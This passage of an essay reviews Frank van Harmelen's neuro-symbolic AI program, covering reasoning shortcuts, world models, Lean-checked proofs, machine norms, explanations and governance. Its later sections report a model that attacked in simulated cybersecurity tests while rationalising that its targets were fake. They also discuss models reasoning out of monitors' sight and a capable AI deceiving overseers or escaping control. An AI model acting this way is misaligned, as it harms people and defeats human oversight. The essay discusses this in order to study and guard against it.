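Only two of those pairs, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, have nonzero probability here, so P(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The next most likely sum is 6, at 0.16.

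If the rule changes from addition to subtraction, the same readings give 3 − 5 = −2 a probability of 0.56 and 5 − 3 = 2 a probability of 0.04. The network needs no retraining because it only learned to read digits. The single network would have to start training again with new outputs and new examples.

The modular system can also learn without anyone labelling the digits. DeepProbLog, a programming language that works this way, trains the network on sums alone. If the correct answer is 8, training raises P(sum = 8) by using the formula to adjust the digit probabilities. In the example, training pushes the first image towards 3 with a strength of 0.7 (the probability that the second image is a 5) and towards 5 with a strength of 0.2.

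### Right sums from wrong digits

In his slides, van Harmelen concludes from examples like this one that neuro-symbolic systems are explainable, robust to changes in the data and "guaranteed safe". All three properties depend on the network reading the digits correctly, which training on sums does not ensure.

Suppose the training data contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 still gets every sum right:

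| Images | Correct reading | Wrong reading | Another wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 and 4 (not in training) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The system gives correct answers that obey the rule, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses these two sums in a test with the digits 0 to 4 and finds exactly three perfect solutions, two of which are shortcuts. The test score cannot reveal the problem if the test contains the same sums as the training data.

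Shortcuts also occur in practice. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a system to detect whether two images, each of a 0 or a 1, show different digits. All 20 training runs solved the task, but in 11 of them the network had swapped 0 and 1. Emile van Krieken has since moved to van Harmelen's university.

In a car, the same fault could kill someone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview that van Krieken co-wrote, considers a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it falsely reports a red light. The main advantage of the modular design was that engineers could change the rules without retraining the network. But if they put this network in an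 ambulance, with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians.

Systems like DeepProbLog guarantee that the output obeys the rule, given the symbols the network has produced, but not that those symbols match what is on the street. A semantic loss guarantees less, because it acts only during training and the finished network can still break the rule. "Guaranteed safe" is therefore too strong a description of either method. *WASF 2026 explores the foundations of neurosymbolic AI*, a report from the Swedish research program WASP, quotes a researcher who lists combinations "guaranteed to behave as intended" among the field's most urgent open questions.

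Van Harmelen's own example is less prone to shortcuts than the restricted one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that shortcuts are impossible if one network reads each digit separately and the training data includes every pair. Two images of the same digit c must add up to 2c, and only the correct reading satisfies this for every digit. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) confirms this in an experiment with random pairs. Across ten training runs, the system read 96.77% of pairs correctly, and the errors were ordinary misreadings that also gave the wrong sum.

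Outside arithmetic, engineers rarely have data that covers every combination, so recent work looks for other ways to detect or prevent shortcuts:

- Checking the task before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) asks when the rules and examples leave only the intended meaning. In the restricted digit task, where 0 + 0 = 0 already fixes the 0, adding the single example 0 + 2 = 2 would be enough.
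- Labelling a few examples of each concept. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares new inputs with these prototypes, which works if the concepts look different enough from each other.
- Training on two tasks at once. A network that has to get both the sum and the product right cannot take the shortcuts in the table, because 2 × 4 is 8 and 3 × 3 is 9.

Marconato and colleagues review ten such remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on a driving benchmark, and none prevented every shortcut.

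Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and have the system report it. In the task with 0s and 1s, a system that cannot tell which digit is which should give 50% to "0 and 1" and 50% to "1 and 0". Most neuro-symbolic systems cannot do this, because they estimate each digit's probabilities independently and multiply them. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four pairs get 25%, including "0 and 0", even though the digits must differ. Training therefore drives the system to be certain of one reading, whether or not it is correct. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, avoid this by filling in the symbols in steps, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. After reading the first digit as 0, the system can read the second as 1. They report better accuracy than earlier neuro-symbolic predictors, including on a rule-based driving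 task.

Such a system still can't determine which symbol means zero, but it can detect this uncertainty and refer the doubtful cases to a person for labeling. This fits van Harmelen's wider program well. A person is needed even if the machine is good at the task, because the data don't determine what a symbol means.

### Language models and world models

In his slides, van Harmelen addresses the objection that combining learning with symbolic reasoning is unnecessary because language models are purely neural and work very well. He replies that they are models of language and "not world models". A world model is an internal representation of what the world is like and how it behaves, which a system can use to predict and reason. He takes from cognitive science the hypothesis that minds work by building and manipulating such representations, and concludes that AI will also need them, in a form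 that is partly neural and partly symbolic.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model learns from what it is trained on. A network that predicts text may need to represent the world in order to predict well. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal representation, the moves it predicted changed to match.

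Other evidence favors van Harmelen. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions from New York taxi rides. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced detours. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) point out that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols, and they reject the view that scaling the models up will be enough.

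*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) addresses a related argument, that models reason poorly because they lack causal understanding and grounding in the world. It argues that if reasoning models become as reliable as systems that have both, their absence can no longer explain a failure to reason.

The evidence fits the view that language models have partial world models, which vary in quality and which people cannot easily inspect. It does not support the claim that they have none. This is consistent with Van Harmelen's prediction that world models will be partly neural. The argument for the symbolic part then has to be that people can check and correct it.

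### Loose coupling and the proofs of 2026

In March 2026 van Harmelen gave a keynote at ICAART, a conference on software agents and AI. According to the abstract in ICAART's *Keynote Lectures*, he proposed building neuro-symbolic systems from "loosely coupled components" arranged in repeatable patterns. In software engineering, loosely coupled components exchange results through a simple interface, so engineers can test or replace one without rebuilding the others. DeepProbLog is more tightly coupled because its network learns to read digits through the addition rule, which makes shortcuts possible. An engineer could prevent the shortcut by training the network on labelled digits and attaching the rule afterwards, but this would require the labels.

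The abstract also repeats the old list of weaknesses, including that learning systems "generalize poorly". As a general statement this was out of date by 2026, and mathematics is the clearest counterexample. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so formally that a program can check every step. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions in Lean.

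This is a loosely coupled neuro-symbolic system. De Boer and colleagues drew nearly the same diagram in 2024 for a language model that proposes mathematical statements and a symbolic prover that tests them. The model can be opaque because the checker accepts or rejects the proof independently. A mathematician can therefore trust the result without trusting the model, and a newer model will work with the same checker.

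But the neural side did the part that people had found hard. Symbolic provers had existed for decades without settling these questions. It is also hard to describe the proofs as reproduced linguistic patterns, since nobody had written them before. They are weaker evidence about world models, because mathematical objects, unlike streets and patients, are fully defined by statements.

Lean's guarantee has the same limit as the car's. Lean verifies that the proof follows from the definitions as written, but people still have to confirm that those definitions capture what mathematicians mean by VP and VNP. Experts can do this for a theorem by reading a limited number of definitions. For the same assurance about a treatment plan, a hospital would first need a formal definition of a good plan for the patient and a reliable way to represent the patient in symbols.

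## Responsible behavior, explanation and his views on governance

Deciding what makes a treatment plan good is partly a moral problem, since a plan that adds months to a patient's life may require her to give up things she values more. The CARE requirement of responsibility covers such problems. Akata and colleagues divide responsibility into ethical reasoning about systems, which people do when they design, regulate or sue over a machine, and ethical reasoning by systems, which the machine does while it runs.

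### Reasoning about machines and by machines

When a partly autonomous system causes harm, it is often unclear who should pay. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays even if it did nothing wrong. If the law reverses the burden of proof, the manufacturer pays unless it can show that it was not at fault. Akata and colleagues also mention compulsory certification. They separate these legal questions from questions about minds. A legal person, such as a company, does not have to be a moral agent, and an autonomous machine does not have to be conscious. A court can therefore decide who pays for a robot's mistake without deciding whether the robot is conscious or a moral agent.

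Liability rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, designers can use "design for values", in which they find out what everyone affected cares about, look for conflicts and turn abstract values into requirements that engineers can implement. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that this last step needs more research.

A machine can reason with norms that designers encode in advance or that users state while the system is running. Encoding norms in advance has worked best in law, where programs have long applied tax and social-benefit rules to large numbers of cases. But a person still has to interpret the facts for the program, and writing the rules is slow. Letting users state their norms suits personal technologies better, because how to support someone depends heavily on context.

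### A robot dog with a secret

In one of the agenda's scenarios, a robot dog keeps a teenage girl with leukemia company around the clock during long hospital stays. It answers simple questions about diet and schedule, passes medical questions to the right member of staff, monitors her mood and advises the specialists on it. The scenario doesn't cover what the dog should do if she wants to keep something from the specialists.

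Suppose she tells the dog one night that she has been skipping her tablets, and asks it to keep this secret. In the morning her doctor asks the dog whether she is taking her medicine. The designers might have given the dog these norms, in order of priority:

1. Report anything that puts the patient in serious danger.
2. Keep what she says in confidence private.
3. Answer her doctors' questions about her health.

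The dog then stays silent unless skipping the tablets is seriously dangerous, which it is for chemotherapy but probably not for vitamins. Anti-nausea tablets are harder to judge, because missing one means a bad evening but missing a week of them could make her stop eating. Someone has to decide where serious danger begins, and the dog needs enough medical knowledge to recognize it. A symbolic reasoner could guarantee that the dog follows the ranking but, as with the self-driving car, not that it judges the danger correctly.

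Withholding information is difficult too. If the dog says "I can't discuss that" only when the patient has a secret, the doctor learns that she has one. To avoid this, the dog would have to give the same answer to every question about private conversations, including harmless ones, which would make it less useful to the staff.

The patient could also set her own norms. She might let the dog report pain but not crying, a distinction designers probably wouldn't anticipate. But her doctor and parents can also set norms, which may contradict hers, so designers still have to decide in advance whose instructions take priority on which matters. Her age matters because Dutch law lets patients decide about their own treatment from 16, while patients aged 12 to 15 generally also need their parents' consent.

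The best response may be one that none of these norms prescribes. The dog could do as a good nurse would and tell her that the doctor has asked, explain why the tablets matter and offer to help her raise the subject.

Van Harmelen acknowledges that the Centre is far from building this. In the podcast that VU Amsterdam reported on in May 2025, he said responsibility has "maybe" been the hardest of the four requirements because turning a team's shared norms into something a computer can work with has proved "quite elusive". He saw progress on the other three and said the difficulty was no reason to drop the goal.

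There is little public sign of a breakthrough since. The news page of his group at VU Amsterdam lists no result on shared norms up to October 2026. The closest item is a doctoral thesis from February 2026 on how agents can establish a common understanding of a task. The Centre has more than twenty groups, so others may have made more progress. In 2023 he told Ammodo that the Centre was supervising PhD students jointly with a Dutch consortium on the ethics of disruptive technologies, and that they were developing ethical guidelines for explainable AI. Such guidelines help a system's designers but don't give the system norms of its own.

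### Knowing a norm is not enough

In 2020, an engineer would have had to translate a norm such as "keep her secrets unless she is in danger" into formal rules. Now the engineer can give a language model the sentence itself, and the model can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw. If the main difficulty was getting norms into a machine, language models have removed much of it, but the machine also has to act on those norms.

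In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that an Anthropic model frequently attacked in simulated replays of a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to the institute's October 2026 post on the investigation, telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate.

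Ignorance of the norm cannot explain this. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, so it may have misjudged the facts or been making excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. To establish that the robot dog is discreet, engineers therefore have to put it in the situation many times and count how often it gives the secret away, rather than ask it what it would do. Akata and colleagues asked in 2020 how best to verify that a machine stays within its ethical limits, and this question now looks more urgent than how to encode the norms.

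### What people want from an explanation

A team can correct a partner more easily if it knows the partner's reasons. Akata and colleagues draw on psychology to describe everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, they expect one or two causes rather than the whole chain, and a good explainer starts from what the listener already believes.

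Suppose Ana, who takes warfarin, has a headache and a program recommends paracetamol. A complete explanation would cover her age, kidneys, other drugs and the dose, but Ana wants to know why she can't take the aspirin in her cupboard. The answer is that she is on a blood thinner, and adding aspirin could make her bleed. If she had asked why she should take anything at all, the answer would have been about the headache. Her pharmacist already knows what warfarin does, so he might want to hear that her blood clotted unusually slowly in her last test.

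To choose among these answers, the program needs some idea of what Ana and the pharmacist know, which is another use for theory of mind. It also has to choose which cause to mention, and that choice can mislead. If the program recommended paracetamol because the hospital had too much in stock, the sentence about bleeding would still be true and would probably satisfy everyone, but it would leave out the actual reason.

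An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its decision. Akata and colleagues note that many earlier studies examined how users respond to explanations but not how to make them faithful. One technique they cite, LIME, varies the input and measures how the output changes. If deleting warfarin from Ana's record changes the recommendation and deleting her age does not, LIME would attribute the recommendation to warfarin. LIME works on any classifier, but it only approximates the system's behavior for inputs similar to one case and doesn't use the system's internal workings.

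### Do explanations help people catch errors?

According to Akata and colleagues, studies consistently show that explanations increase users' trust and help them judge whether a decision is accurate. But explanations can also increase trust while making users' judgment worse. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects 10 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrules it 5 times gets 85 cases right. If explanations then persuade her to accept every recommendation, she trusts the program more but gets only 80 right.

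Later experiments support the claim about trust better than the claim about accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. The assistant improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that explanations had no significant effect on whether human-AI teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone.

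Explanations can help if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. The explanation about warfarin is good by this standard, because the pharmacist can look up in seconds whether Ana takes it. A list of 300 numerical weights would not help him check the AI's answer.

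### Models that reason out of sight

In May 2025 van Harmelen said that the world was making a lot of progress on explainable AI. Part of that progress is now being lost for the largest language models. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or monitoring programs can check those steps for signs of trouble. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in a December 2026 post that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers had already said in September that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's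 chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

This strengthens the case for symbolic explanations if the symbols take part in the decision. If a rule about interacting drugs stops the program from recommending aspirin, citing that rule is a faithful explanation. When a reasoner only justifies a network's answer afterwards, as with the hat that the network took for a crown, the explanation may not be faithful, a problem that a proof checker avoids.

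Many hospital decisions fit neither arrangement. A network that recognizes a tumor, for example, follows no written rule, and no checker can certify its answer. For such tasks, researchers also try to read the network's internal activity. Van Harmelen's group works on this too. According to VU Amsterdam, Stefan Schouten and Peter Bloem won a best-paper award in October 2026 for *Probing Without Labels*, which reproduces earlier results on interpreting models.

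### Regulation, Europe and public education

Van Harmelen thinks companies released generative AI too early. VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in Nieuwsuur*, about his appearance on a Dutch current affairs program, quotes him comparing the technology to a new medicine that we prescribe to a couple of hundred million patients without knowing exactly whom it can cure or why it works. He wanted regulation first. VU Amsterdam also reports that, on an anniversary of ChatGPT's release, he said OpenAI had consciously taken risks and that nobody would tolerate this from a pharmaceutical company.

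The comparison is a good argument for testing before release, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. A drug trial measures the effect of a fixed substance on a particular disease, whereas people use a language model for thousands of purposes and its developer may replace it within months. Speaking to Ammodo, Van Harmelen also mentioned the restrictions on human cloning and genetically modified food as a precedent. He was discussing AI that acts on its own initiative, which was still mostly experimental in 2023 but is now an ordinary product.

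European law already contains a duty close to the Centre's aims. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied this duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

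The experiments on explanations suggest that this duty will be hard to fulfil in practice. A doctor may have an override button, know about overreliance and still accept nearly every wrong recommendation. Regulators would learn more by planting known errors among the recommendations and measuring how many the doctor catches.

Van Harmelen considers responsibility a strength of European AI. In the podcast, he contrasted Europe with America, where he said big tech dominates the debate, and China, where he said a "very centralist government" does. Around early 2025, he told VU Amsterdam that ethics teams in America had been disbanded under Trump, that outsiders could not clearly see what China was doing, and that this gave Europe a great opportunity to lead.

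The American trend began before Trump returned to office. In 2023, Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and Meta broke up its responsible AI team. Europe also has less power over the technology than his remarks about leadership imply. It can set conditions for selling AI systems in its market, but American and Chinese companies build the leading models and decide how to train them. He seems well aware of this, since he complained on Nieuwsuur that American tech giants controlled the technology.

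He also wants to educate the public. He told VU Amsterdam that people must understand what AI can and cannot do, and pointed to a free national AI course from the Dutch universities. In May 2026 he visited an Amsterdam primary school to talk to the children about AI. But a course on AI's limits goes out of date quickly, as his own remark about hypotheses did. Lessons on how to check an answer would probably stay useful longer than lessons on which answers AI gets wrong.

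### Partnership and loss of control

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He said scientists should make sure they can control AI before expanding it further (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). After Hinton's departure, the Dutch broadcaster NOS quoted van Harmelen on its website. His group's news page mentions the quotation but does not reproduce it. His 2020 essay, the Ammodo interview and the university's reports of his remarks do not include his view on catastrophic risk from AI. The risks he named to Ammodo were false information, bias and the lack of explanations. The phrase "potentially catastrophic consequences" in the 2020 agenda refers to the consequences of overestimating a system.

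Van Harmelen's closest documented statement on losing control of AI is about whether it will surpass human intelligence. *F. van Harmelen and F. Hermans on dangers and possibilities of AI* (Stichting VU, 2024) reports that he told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* in October 2024 that machine intelligence "will not exceed human intelligence, it will be different". He added that each would surpass the other in certain ways. This does not settle whether people could lose control, because a system that surpassed them only at breaking into computers and hiding its plans might still escape their control.

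The CARE requirements describe a partner that is already on the team's side. People who worry about control ask how the team would know that it is. Several of the abilities that make a good partner would also help a bad one. A machine with a theory of mind can predict what its overseers will notice, and one that tailors its explanations to its listeners can tell them what they want to hear. This worry is more than speculation, because a model was found to attack despite saying that the attack would do harm. Engineers therefore need safeguards that work even if the machine isn't cooperating, such as limits on what it can access and monitors it cannot influence.

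However, control alone would not address van Harmelen's main concern. A company could use a perfectly obedient system to replace its staff or to make decisions that the people affected cannot question. An obedient robot dog could report to the hospital everything the patient says, which would give her good reason to stop talking to it.
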